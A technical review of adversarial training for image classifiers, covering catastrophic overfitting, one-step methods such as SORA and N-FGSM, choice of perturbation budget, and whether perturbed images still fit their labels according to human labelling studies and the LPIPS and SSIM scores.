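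Robust accuracy is an average over the test images, even when it is measured with a strong attack. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) looked for inputs that are more fragile than this average suggests. They gave wrong labels to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, choosing images close to a decision boundary, and trained a network adversarially. Their audit then searched for perturbations that made the network predict the original labels. At 8/255, it succeeded for 91.1% of the planted images that the network had learned with the wrong label, while a targeted attack on ordinary images succeeded for 36.8%. The comparison favours the audit, because its perturbations push the network towards the correct label. The result is still good evidence that a robust accuracy figure can hide a group of very fragile inputs.

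### Catastrophic overfitting

The FGSM-trained network in the table suffered from catastrophic overfitting. In one-step training, robustness to PGD can grow normally for several passes through the data and then disappear within a single pass. This loss is hard to detect from clean accuracy, and accuracy under FGSM rises, so the training figures appear to improve.

Teymourian and colleagues tested such a network, trained at 8/255, on FGSM perturbations of different sizes. It classified 38.2% of the images correctly at 3/255, 91.3% at 5/255 and 58.1% at 9/255. Both larger perturbations did less damage than the smallest, which should not happen in a robust network. Teymourian and colleagues call this epsilon overfitting, meaning that the network has adapted to perturbations of certain sizes instead of to all sizes up to the limit.

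A second-order approximation explains how this can happen. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and let every pixel value move by α in the direction of its gradient's sign. Then

L(α) ≈ L(0) + α‖g‖₁ + ½cα²

where c is the curvature of the loss along that direction. If c is negative, the loss rises to a peak at α = ‖g‖₁/|c| and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. An FGSM step that goes further still produces an image with a lower loss than the clean one. Training on that image does nothing about the vulnerable region in between, and the network can reduce its training loss by bending the surface even more. PGD, with its shorter steps, is less likely to miss the peak.

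This also explains why larger budgets make the collapse more likely. For a given curvature, a longer step is more likely to land beyond the peak.

Most remedies make the perturbations less predictable or adjust their size. In 2020, Wong, Rice and Kolter added a random start to FGSM. In the tests by Teymourian and colleagues, one small CIFAR-10 network trained this way reached 42.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, but a wider network still collapsed to 0%. De Jorge and colleagues introduced N-FGSM in 2022. It starts from noise of up to twice the budget, adds a full FGSM step and does not clip the result to the budget. With a nominal budget of 8/255, a pixel value can therefore change by up to 24 levels.

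N-FGSM uses larger perturbations than plain FGSM, yet it collapses less often. This conflicts with an earlier explanation that random starts help by making the average perturbation smaller. Teymourian and colleagues argue that the variety of sizes helps instead, because the network can no longer adapt to a single size.

They trained CIFAR-10 networks with four one-step methods at increasing budgets. MultiGrad computes gradients from three random starts and moves only those pixel values for which all three agree on the direction. ATAS takes smaller steps on images with large gradients. SORA is their own method. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under ten-step PGD:

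| Method | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 87.4% / 66.4% | 79.1% / 48.7% | 69.4% / 37.5% | 61.2% / 29.2% |
| SORA | 87.9% / 66.9% | 79.9% / 48.6% | 72.2% / 37.3% | 67.7% / 27.1% |
| MultiGrad | 87.6% / 66.5% | 80.6% / 48.2% | 73.5% / 36.7% | 74.9% / 0.0% |
| ATAS | 90.6% / 61.5% | 87.3% / 41.9% | 86.9% / 12.1% | 83.9% / 8.9% |

One entry here, MultiGrad at 8/255, differs from the original table, which lists 43.3%. The detailed tables give 43.3% as MultiGrad's AutoAttack result and 48.2% as its PGD accuracy.

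MultiGrad does as well as the others up to 12/255 but loses all robustness at 16/255, where its clean accuracy is slightly higher than at 12/255. ATAS begins to fail at 12/255, where its robust accuracy varies widely between runs, with a standard deviation of almost ten points.

Teymourian and colleagues do not state the size of the test attack for these figures, but the figures only fit an attack as large as the training budget. The attack therefore quadruples in size across the row, so N-FGSM's fall from 66.4% to 29.2% does not mean that training at larger budgets makes a network less robust. In a separate test, an N-FGSM network trained at 8/255 kept 27.9% accuracy at 13/255 and 14.2% at 17/255, well below what networks trained at 12/255 and 16/255 achieve against attacks of about those sizes. Training at larger budgets does make a network more robust to larger attacks, but training N-FGSM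 at 16/255 instead of 4/255 lowers its clean accuracy by 26 points.

### How SORA chooses its step size

SORA estimates where the peak of the loss lies and limits the step accordingly. For each batch it works as follows:

1. Add random noise between −ε and ε to every pixel value, and compute the gradient g at that point.
2. Move every value in the direction of its gradient's sign, by a random amount between 0 and the current maximum step α*.
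3. Clip the values to the valid pixel range and train on the result. The backward pass of this training step also supplies the gradient g′ at the perturbed image.
4. Compute r = Σ sign(gᵢ)g′ᵢ / ‖g‖₁, which compares the slope of the loss along the attack direction after the step with the slope before it.
5. Update a running average of r, in which the newest batch counts for 5%, and use it to set the maximum step for a later batch:

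α* = min(2ε, 0.02 / (1 − r))

If r is 1 or more, the loss has not flattened and α* is 2ε. The formula follows from the second-order approximation, in which the slope changes at a constant rate. If a step of α halves the slope, a step of 2α would bring it to zero. In general, the slope reaches zero after a step of α/(1 − r). Teymourian and colleagues replace α in the numerator with the constant 0.02 to keep the estimate stable. At a budget of 8/255, the maximum step is 16/255 when r is above about 0.68. It shrinks to about 10/255 if the slope halves and to about 5/255 if the slope falls to zero.

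All of this uses gradients that one-step training computes anyway, so SORA needs no extra passes through the network. The same two gradients can also serve as an early warning, since in one FGSM run their directions began to diverge about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SORA nearly always used the largest permitted step, so its adaptive part had little effect. This fits the table, where its results are close to N-FGSM's. At 16/255, SORA has 6.5 points more clean accuracy than N-FGSM but 2.1 points less robust accuracy.

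The difference is much larger on PathMNIST, a set of tiny images of colorectal tissue in nine classes. SORA reached 35.5% accuracy there under AutoAttack and N-FGSM 1.9%, while training on ten-step PGD reached 50.7%. Part of SORA's lead comes from tuning, because Teymourian and colleagues chose two of its settings on PathMNIST but ran N-FGSM with settings intended for other data. Halving N-FGSM's step raised its accuracy under PGD from 18.8% to 37.1%, compared with 43.6% for SORA. The same change lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.7% to 39.8%, which supports their claim that one-step methods need new settings for each dataset. SORA is also sensitive to its settings, since raising the constant from 0.02 to 0.05 cut its PGD accuracy on PathMNIST from 45.6% to 19.9%.

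A test of SORA's components also qualifies the argument about variety. Removing the adaptive maximum cut accuracy under PGD on PathMNIST from 45.6% to 17.2%, while removing the random step amounts lowered it only to 45.4%. The right step size mattered far more than random variation around it, although the random start still provided some variation.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) instead attributes the collapse to a gradual drift in the network's weights. The fast training method it starts from collapsed in half of its runs. With an added guard, none of the four runs collapsed, and they averaged 50.45% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, about half a percentage point above the strongest published fast method. Four runs are few, though, since even if each still had an even chance of collapsing, there would be a one in sixteen chance that none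 did.

### Which training budget suits which attack

The obvious choice is to train at the size of the expected attack. Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, tested this by training a small CIFAR-10 network, ResNet18, at every l∞ budget from 1/255 to 12/255. They then attacked each version with 20-step PGD at a range of sizes. The best training budget was always larger than the attack: 2/255 for an attack of 1/255, 4/255 for 2/255, 8/255 for 4/255 and 11/255 for 6/255. Some of the accuracies under attack were:

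| Test attack | Trained at 2/255 | Trained at 4/255 | Trained at 8/255 | Trained at 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 77.9% | 79.1% | 76.7% | 71.0% |
| 4/255 | 56.4% | 65.5% | 68.5% | 65.2% |
| 8/255 | 19.4% | 36.2% | 48.8% | 52.5% |
| 12/255 | 4.3% | 15.5% | 31.2% | 39.3% |

Sridhar and colleagues recommend "overdesigning", which means raising the perturbation budget in training above the expected attack strength until the error on held-out images starts to grow. One plausible reason this helps is that robustness carries over only partly from training images to new images, so training with a wider margin leaves roughly the intended margin on the new ones.

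The gain depends on the network. Training at 12/255 instead of 8/255 added 3.8 points for ResNet18 against an attack of 8/255, but only 1.0 point for a wider network. These figures come from PGD attacks, and a stronger attack could erase a difference this small.

Sridhar and colleagues were surprised that the largest training budget was not the best against every smaller attack, because they put the clean accuracy of all their models at around 85%. Their results cast doubt on that figure for the largest budget. The ResNet18 trained at 12/255 has an accuracy of 71.0% against a 2/255 attack, and loses about six points for every 2/255 added to the attack. Extrapolating this trend to no attack suggests a clean accuracy of about 77%. A model that makes more mistakes on clean images also makes more on slightly perturbed ones, so its poor result against weak attacks is not very surprising.

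The newer SORA experiments also show that perturbations beyond the test budget can help, but the benefit shrinks quickly. Teymourian and colleagues kept the budget at 8/255 and varied only the cap on the training step. With a cap of 1.5 times the budget, a CIFAR-10 network reached 84.0% clean accuracy and 45.7% under PGD. A cap of twice the budget gave 79.8% and 48.7%, and a cap of 2.5 times gave 75.9% and 49.4%. Each increase lowered clean accuracy by about four points, while the first raised robust accuracy by three points and the second by less than one.

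The best budget was much smaller when Sridhar and colleagues tested the same networks on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C:

| Training budget | ResNet18 | Wider network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 58.5% |
| 2/255 | 82.0% | 84.0% |
| 4/255 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| 8/255 | 75.5% | 76.7% |
| 12/255 | 69.4% | 68.5% |

Both networks did best when trained with perturbations limited to 2/255, which is far too small for defence. ResNet18 trained at this limit keeps only 19.4% accuracy under an attack of 8/255. The size of the improvement over ordinary training is less certain because the baselines seem to have been weak. Without adversarial training, the wider network scored lower than the smaller one.

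### When adversarial training lowers robust accuracy

In all these experiments, adversarial training improved robustness to the attack it trained on unless training collapsed. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, identified a setting in which it reduces that robustness, even when the attack is computed exactly and doesn't change the true label. This requires both a small number of training examples and a "directed" attack, meaning one that concentrates on the part of the input that identifies the class. Examples include a sticker on a road sign and motion blur on a flying bird.

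They proved the effect for a linear classifier. Suppose each input has 1,000 numbers. The first is +6 for one class and −6 for the other, and the remaining 999 are noise with a standard deviation of 1. An attacker may change only the first number, by up to 4.5. This can't flip its sign, so a perfect classifier would use only that number to determine the class.

With only 50 training examples, the classifier can also separate the two classes by their noise, because 50 random vectors in 999 dimensions lie far apart. Training that maximises the margin between the classes uses both the signal and the noise. It weights the signal in proportion to its distance from zero, which is 6, and the noise by about √(999/50) ≈ 4.5. In adversarial training, the attack reduces the signal's distance from zero to 1.5, so the signal's weight falls to 1.5 while the noise's weight stays at about 4.5.

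On new examples the noise only causes errors. Under attack, the remaining signal of 1.5 contributes 6 × 1.5 = 9 to the score after ordinary training, or about two standard deviations of the noise term, so the error is roughly 2%. After adversarial training it contributes 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, or half a standard deviation, and the error is roughly 31%. Clarysse and colleagues proved that in this setting, with fewer examples than dimensions, the error under attack rises steadily with the training budget. The result also holds for attacks that may change any of the numbers if the changes add up to a small total, because the worst such attack puts the whole change into the signal.

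The same mechanism can affect other classifiers. Adversarial training makes a classifier rely less on whatever the attacker can change, which reduces the errors caused by perturbations. But a directed attack changes the information the classifier needs, so errors on clean inputs can increase by more than the errors caused by perturbations decrease.

Clarysse and colleagues observed this in image networks too. On small subsets of CIFAR-10, they trained and tested against a 2-by-2-pixel black square placed wherever it did the most harm. Adversarial training gave a higher robust error than ordinary training when there were few examples and a lower one when there were enough. They also pasted water birds and land birds onto varied backgrounds and let the attacker blur, darken or brighten only the bird. With 20 training images, robust error increased with the attack budget used in training. Adversarial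 training began to help against the lighting attack at about 200 images.

Early stopping, a common remedy for robust overfitting, did not remove the effect. Searching less thoroughly for the worst square during training gave better results, whereas in catastrophic overfitting the weak attack is the problem.

The warning applies to small datasets and to visible changes that hide part of the object. It does not contradict the usual results on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. A small l∞ budget forces the attacker to spread the change over the whole picture, and much of the change's effect comes from patterns that a person would ignore.

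### The highest robust accuracies so far

Bunzel's survey of July 2026 covers the RobustBench leaderboard, which ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. The leading models were:

| Test set and budget | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy of all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l∞ 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.5% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-100, l∞ 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.1% | 32.1% |
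| ImageNet, l∞ 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.8% | 46.7% |

The four leading models and the newest entries on the leaderboard all date from 2024, so later models may have exceeded these figures without being listed.

Amini and colleagues built all four with MeanSparse, which modifies a trained network to suppress small deviations of its internal features from their averages. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead lists a model by Bartoldson and colleagues as first on CIFAR-10. The two models have the same architecture, so the rankings may differ only in whether they include models modified with MeanSparse.

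On CIFAR-10, much of the progress comes from larger networks and from additional training images generated by diffusion models. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) tested up to 50 million generated images, a thousand times the size of the original training set, and found that the number of images still matters. It also used the diffusion model's internal representations of images as an additional training signal, which improved both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

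Extra data explains less of the progress on ImageNet, where 29 of the 30 models on the leaderboard use none. Average clean accuracy among these robust models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024, probably because of better architectures and training methods. The leading model is a large Swin network, which is a transformer, while earlier work used convolutional networks.

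## Sample fidelity: when a perturbed image no longer fits its label

Even the best CIFAR-10 model misclassifies about a quarter of the test images under attack at 8/255. This error rate and adversarial training both rely on the assumption that every perturbed image keeps its true label. If an attack changes a picture of a horse so that people see a dog, a model that answers "dog" is marked wrong in testing, and training on that image with its original label teaches the model to classify dogs as horses.

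### The oracle label and ε*(x)

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, write the oracle label of an image x, the class that people see in it, as O(x). If they see nothing they can name, O(x) takes a special value, ⊥, for "no label". For a clean image in the dataset, O(x) equals the given label y. The smallest change that gives x a different true label has the size

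ε*(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that O(x + δ) is neither y nor ⊥

ε*(x) does not account for changes that only make the image unreadable, although these also spoil a training sample. A perturbation budget below ε*(x) therefore prevents the image from becoming a picture of another class, but the image can still become unreadable.

Nobody can calculate ε*(x), because O is a human judgement, not a formula, but a single example can bound it from above. If someone turns a 3 into a 5 without changing any pixel value by more than 0.4, then ε*(x) is at most 0.4 for that 3. Failed attempts don't bound it from below, because a different edit might succeed. It is therefore much easier to show that a budget is too large than that it is small enough.

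The perturbation size at which an image may no longer fit its label also differs from image to image. Replacing a small bird in a large photograph takes a smaller change in the l2 norm than replacing one that fills the frame, so a budget that is safe for the second image may be too large for the first.

### Sensitivity and invariance examples

A model can fail on a perturbed image in two opposite ways. In a sensitivity example, the usual kind of adversarial example, the model changes its answer although people still see the original class. In an invariance example, people see a different class but the model keeps its original answer.

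A model can avoid one kind of error completely and still be highly vulnerable to the other. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same label for every input. No perturbation can change its output, so it has no sensitivity examples, but one can turn any image it classifies correctly into an image of any other class without changing the output.

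Their second case is more realistic. On MNIST, a classifier can round every pixel value to black or white before classifying the digit. This makes it very robust in the l∞ norm, since nearly all pixel values are close to 0 or 1 and a moderate change does not move them across the 0.5 threshold. But rounding also erases a grey stroke just below the threshold, so an image that people read as a 4 can become identical to a 1.

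Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, searched directly for large perturbations that do not change a network's answer. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations reached an l2 length of about 16, roughly that of the image content. The attacked network still gave the original label with almost full confidence. A second network, used as a stand-in for human viewers, recognised only 48.5% of the images, and a pilot with five people also suggested that the images were hard to recognise. An adversarially trained network was no more resistant to the attack. The images become coloured noise rather than another class, so their oracle label is ⊥ and they are not strictly invariance examples. However, they show that a model's own confidence is not a reliable check on whether a perturbed sample still shows its object.

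### Why no single budget prevents both errors

Tramèr and colleagues argue that robustness within a fixed norm budget cannot prevent both kinds of error. The argument has five steps:

1. People can label many images that the dataset does not contain, including perturbed ones, and a good classifier should agree with them on all of these.
2. A norm measures differences in pixel values, not in meaning. For some image x, the nearest image of another class, x₂, is therefore closer than some other image x₁ that shows the same class as x.
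3. By definition, x₂ lies at distance ε*(x), and x₁ lies farther away.
4. If the training budget is smaller than ε*(x), training does not cover x₁. The model may misclassify it, which is a sensitivity error.
5. If the budget is larger than ε*(x), it covers x₂. A model that is robust within the budget gives x₂ the label of x, which is an invariance error.

The argument depends mostly on step 2, which a pair of edited ImageNet photographs supports. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a change with an l2 length of 19. Random noise of the same length, spread over the whole photograph, is imperceptible. If a model labels the original photograph a goldfinch and its label stays the same under every change of length 19, it must also label the pineapple a goldfinch.

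Step 5 is stronger than step 4. If the budget is too large, the error in step 5 is unavoidable for any model that meets the training goal. With a small budget, the error in step 4 is possible but not certain, because the model may classify x₁ correctly for other reasons. For example, a digit shifted by three pixels is far from the original in any of these norms, yet ordinary augmentation with shifted copies teaches a model to recognise it. The argument is therefore mainly against large budgets, and against expecting a norm budget to provide full robustness by itself. It does not show that training at a small budget does harm.

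Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. They prove that building such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Given an aligned distance, one can classify any new image perfectly by taking one labelled image from each class, ten in all for digits, and using the label of the closest one. Alignment guarantees that the closest one belongs to the right class. Conversely, given a perfect classifier, one can define an aligned distance as 0 between two images it puts in the same class and 1 otherwise.

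This lemma puts a perfect distance out of reach, but it leaves room for measures that do better than the l∞ norm and for budgets small enough for nearly all images. Alignment requires every photograph of a cat to be closer to every other cat than to any dog, but adversarial training needs only a region around each image in which the label holds. That region may be smaller than the largest possible one.

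### Digits that changed their label

To test the argument, Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST, which they considered the only image dataset on which models had become robust to large perturbations. Their automated attack does not use a model. It rotates, shifts, shears and resizes training images from other classes, picks a resulting image that is close to the digit being perturbed, and moves the digit towards that image as far as the perturbation limit allows. One of the group also edited 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

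Forty people labelled these images, mixed with unmodified digits. A label counted as changed if at least 70% of the raters agreed on the same new one:

| l∞ budget | Changed, automated attack (100 images) | Changed, edited by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Another automated attack limited the number of changed pixels instead of the size of each change. It gave 55 of 100 digits a new label and changed an average of 26 of the 784 pixels in its successful examples.

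The automated figures are lower bounds. Each success proves that ε*(x) lies within the budget for that digit, but a failure may only mean that the attack missed a perturbation that exists. The jump from 37% to 88% under the same limit suggests that this happened often. These results are compatible with Goodfellow and colleagues' observation that people easily read digits perturbed at 0.25, because those perturbations exploited the weaknesses of an ordinary network, while these are meant to change which digit a person sees.

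Robust models gave the new human labels for changed digits less often than an ordinary network did. Of the 21 digits that changed at 0.3, the ordinary network gave the new label for a third, and a network trained with PGD at 0.3 gave it for none. When Tramèr and colleagues trained networks at budgets from 0 to 0.4, agreement with the human labels fell as the budget rose, even at budgets below 0.1. A network trained at 0.2 had almost no robustness to a PGD attack of 0.3, with only 6% accuracy, but it was still more likely than an ordinary network to keep the old label on digits that had changed at 0.3 or more.

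One certified model has a mathematical proof that, for 87% of the test digits, no change of up to 0.4 alters the model's correct answer. On the 100 automated examples at 0.4, the model returned the original test label 96% of the time. But it agreed with the human raters on only about 60% of them (the paper's introduction gives 60%, its results section 63%), and on 12% of the handmade examples, which is about the level of guessing. The proof is valid, but it shows only that the model's answer stays the same, and for many of these images the answer should have changed.

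Surprisingly, such a model can still score well on ordinary test digits. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to features that are more robust than they should be. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white, so crude properties predict the class better than they would for handwriting in general. For instance, the number of bright pixels predicts fairly well whether a digit in this dataset is an 8, and a change of 0.4 per pixel barely affects that number.

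The same problem appears in a small mathematical model. Suppose the first feature of an input is +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign defines the true class. A second feature is +1 or −1 and matches the class in about 95% of a cleaned-up dataset, but hardly at all outside it. A classifier that uses only the second feature has about 95% accuracy on that dataset, and no change smaller than 1 can flip its answer. Training with perturbations of up to 0.99 favors this classifier, because a change of just over 0.5 can reverse the sign of the first feature. That change also reverses the true class, so the classifier keeps its answer when the correct answer has changed.

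If this explanation is right, ordinary augmentation should help by breaking the accidental link between the second feature and the class. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks on digits that were rotated, shifted and then perturbed within an l∞ budget. These networks agreed with the human labels more often than networks trained on perturbations alone. High robustness at large budgets also became harder to reach, as expected if some perturbed digits no longer fit their labels. Still, the networks trained at large budgets agreed with people less often than the ordinary network did.

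These findings concern budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 on simple digits, about ten times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. For colour images, Tramèr and colleagues could cite only scattered earlier results, such as l∞ changes of 25/255 that reliably misled human labellers on CIFAR-10. They expected the problem to appear on harder datasets once models became robust enough.

### Invalid samples on CIFAR-10 at 8/255

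Bartoldson and colleagues found it on CIFAR-10 at the standard budget. They started from the question of how robust a model could become with unlimited resources. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million generated images, and fitted a formula to the loss on attacked test images:

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow, while E remains. Two of the constants depend on how closely the generated images match real ones. For a perfect match, the fit gives A = 6.69, α = 0.24, B = 9.89, β = 0.23 and E = 0.48.

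A linear formula then converts the loss L to accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack: accuracy ≈ 1.2575 − 0.7496 L. With unlimited parameters and data, L falls to 0.48, so the formula predicts that accuracy will level off at 89.8%, no matter how much computing power goes into training.

This is a long extrapolation, since the best model Bartoldson and colleagues trained reached 73.71% under AutoAttack. They estimated that reaching the human level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times what that model required. The height of the plateau also depends on the formula. With a second formula, which handles poor-quality training images better, E is 0.52, and the same conversion gives about 87%.

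A loss that no amount of training removes could mean that the formula is wrong or that part of the test is impossible. To find out which, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images that their best model misclassified under AutoAttack at 8/255. Three people labelled the attacked versions and rated their confidence as low or high, then did the same for the clean versions. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions.

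On average, the people labeled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, and GPT-4 labeled 44% correctly. Each person did at least 21% worse on the attacked images than on the clean ones. Bartoldson and colleagues called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four raters gave it the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid.

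In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the model. Bartoldson and colleagues call these images deceptive. In one, a cat had come to look like a bird, and in another, a horse looked like a dog. The other invalid images are ambiguous, with no clear object. In the terms of Tramèr and colleagues, the deceptive images have crossed ε*(x), and most of the ambiguous ones have ended up at ⊥.

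Removing the invalid images from the test changes the scores as follows:

| | All 10,000 images | Without the 727 invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People (estimate) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The estimate of human accuracy is an upper bound because it assumes that people would label all 7,371 other attacked images correctly, which nobody tested. It also covers only perturbations designed to fool a network, not ones designed to fool people.

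The study is small, and its three human raters all belonged to the research team. They knew the dataset and the purpose of the work and received little training for the task. The team has published some of the images as an online quiz so that others can add their judgements.

The choice of images also matters. The model's clean accuracy is 93.68%, so about 630 of the 2,629 images are ones it misclassifies without any attack. The raters also made mistakes on the clean versions, so some of the 727 images were probably unclear before the attack. Bartoldson and colleagues looked for invalid images only among the model's errors, and removing those can only raise its score. If the attack also changed the true label of some images on which the model kept its answer, the test counts those invariance errors as successes.

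Bartoldson and colleagues report that roughly 10% of the attacked images no longer fit their labels. That figure is the estimated human error rate of 9.5%, while the images they judged invalid make up 7.3% of the test set. The close match between the human score and the predicted plateau is suggestive, but both numbers could easily be off by several points. The finding that some labels change at 8/255 doesn't depend on that match, because it is based on hundreds of images that people misread after the attack, and anyone can look at the published ones.

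For data augmentation, the relevant rate is how often this happens during training. An appendix to the study gives one example but no rate. The ten-step PGD attack used in training turned a horse into something that people might call a dog, a horse or a mixture of the two, while the training label remained "horse". So the weaker attacks used in training can also produce invalid samples. The 7.3% from the test is not the training rate, since it comes from a stronger attack on a finished model. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing invalid samples from training too, but did not try it.

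### How 8/255 can be imperceptible and still change a label

Many papers describe perturbations of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 as imperceptible. Teymourian and colleagues, for example, cited the original definition of adversarial examples as imperceptible changes and kept 8/255 for most of their datasets. For grey-scale images of tissue, they reduced the budget to 3/255 to avoid accidentally changing the true label. They based these choices on convention and caution rather than on a test with human raters.

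Part of the disagreement arises because noticing that an image has been altered is different from giving it a new label. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) tested whether people noticed perturbations of up to 8/255 in photographs of birds. People almost always missed the smallest changes but noticed the larger ones fairly often. Someone who notices a faint texture on a photograph can still name the bird. People can also miss a change and name the wrong animal, especially without the original for comparison, which is how the deceptive CIFAR-10 images work.

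Whether a perturbed image still fits its label depends mostly on which model the attack targets. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) perturbed ImageNet photographs using networks that differed only in their training. Crowdsourced participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab. Perturbations computed on an ordinary network barely affected their answers at any l2 budget up to 30. At a budget of 30, perturbations computed on an adversarially trained network led participants to choose a category other than the original about 90% of the time.

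Gaziv and colleagues also used a robust network to push images towards a chosen category. People then picked that category 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Blending in a real photograph of the target category within the same size limit had no such effect. Viewing times between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds made little difference, so the network's effect on people's choices doesn't depend on very brief viewing.

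This experiment shows that two perturbations of the same size can have completely different effects on the true label, depending on which network supplied the gradients. It does not show that labels change at 8/255, because its budget is larger than usual. The photographs have 150,528 values, so if pixel values run from 0 to 1, an l2 length of 30 corresponds to an average change of about 20/255 per value.

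An attack changes the features a model relies on. An ordinary network uses many faint patterns that people ignore, and an attack can raise its loss most easily by altering those. Adversarial training reduces the network's reliance on these patterns. An attack on the trained network then has to change features that people also rely on, such as edges, textures and the colours of body parts. The more robust the model, the more an attack has to change what a person sees in the picture.

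The division is not always clear. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reports that adversarial images raise human error rates when people have very little time to look. The control used perturbations flipped upside down, which have the same statistics but no longer match the image, so added noise alone does not explain the effect. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) finds differences even among perturbations with the same budget of 16/255. Most survived the random augmentations used in training, and the network still gave the attacker's chosen label about 95% of the time. For perturbations that rarely fooled other networks, however, the network returned to the original label after augmentation in about 86% of cases. The paper interprets this as a continuous range, from perturbations that alter real features of the data to perturbations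 that exploit quirks of one network.

Whether an image still fits its label after a perturbation of 8/255 depends on the network used to compute the perturbation, which explains most of the disagreement over that budget. With an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the perturbation usually looks like faint noise and the image still fits its label. With one of the most robust networks, a perturbation of the same size can make a cat look like a bird. Checking perturbed images from an ordinary network therefore doesn't establish that images from a robust network would still fit their labels.

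The same reasoning suggests that fidelity falls during adversarial training even if ε stays constant. At first, the network relies on faint patterns, so the attack changes little that people can see. As the network becomes robust, its perturbed samples are more likely to be invalid. These studies did not measure how the rate of invalid samples changes over the course of training. The rate should also rise with ε, and Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training is one method designed for values of ε large enough to change some images' correct labels.

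### LPIPS and SSIM

Human labels are expensive, so researchers often report an automatic score for how much a perturbation alters an image. The two most common are SSIM and LPIPS.

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the same small window in both images. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the average pixel values in the two windows, σ₁² and σ₂² their variances, and σ₁₂ the covariance between them. Then

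SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c₁)(2σ₁₂ + c₂) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂))

The first factors in the numerator and denominator compare brightness, and the second factors compare contrast and pattern. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. The final score is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) measures how much two images differ in the internal activations they produce in a trained image network such as AlexNet. It weights these differences so that the result matches human judgements of which of two distorted images looks closer to an original. Identical images score 0, and higher scores mean a larger difference.

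Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, give both scores for a large collection of images perturbed to fool detectors of AI-generated pictures. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, provide useful points of comparison, because they also scored two harmless operations. One saves the image as a high-quality JPEG file, and the other crops it by two pixels and resizes it:

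| Change to the image | Source | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-quality JPEG | Khanmohammadi and colleagues | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| Attack at 8/255 | Khanmohammadi and colleagues | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Two-pixel crop and resize | Khanmohammadi and colleagues | 0.074 | 0.696 |
| Attack at 8/255 | Eddoubi and colleagues | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| Attack at 16/255 | Eddoubi and colleagues | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| Attack at 32/255 | Eddoubi and colleagues | 0.40 | 0.47 |

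In the collection by Eddoubi and colleagues, distortion grows steadily with the perturbation budget. At 8/255, the attack by Khanmohammadi and colleagues distorts images about as much as the small crop does when measured by LPIPS, and much less when measured by SSIM. They conclude that the perturbation is small but not strictly invisible, since people who look closely can spot it in a minority of images. Eddoubi and colleagues likewise treat a low LPIPS value as a sign of low measured distortion, not as proof that people can't see the change.

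Neither score establishes that an image has kept its label. An image can have a low SSIM and still fit its label. The crop keeps every object in the frame, yet its SSIM of 0.70 is not far above the 0.63 of an attack at 16/255, because SSIM compares windows at fixed positions and the crop moves the content slightly.

An image can also score high when its label is wrong, because SSIM averages over the whole picture. Suppose an attack replaces a small bird that fills 2% of a photograph. Even if the SSIM drops to 0 there and stays at 1 everywhere else, the average is 0.98, which is higher than the high-quality JPEG's score. LPIPS usually averages over positions too. Both scores measure only the distance from the original image, so a change that crosses a class boundary can score the same as an equally large one that doesn't.

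A dataset with low average distortion can still contain heavily distorted images. Khanmohammadi and colleagues measured a mean LPIPS of 0.067 at 8/255, but individual images reached 0.385, close to the average that Eddoubi and colleagues found at 32/255.

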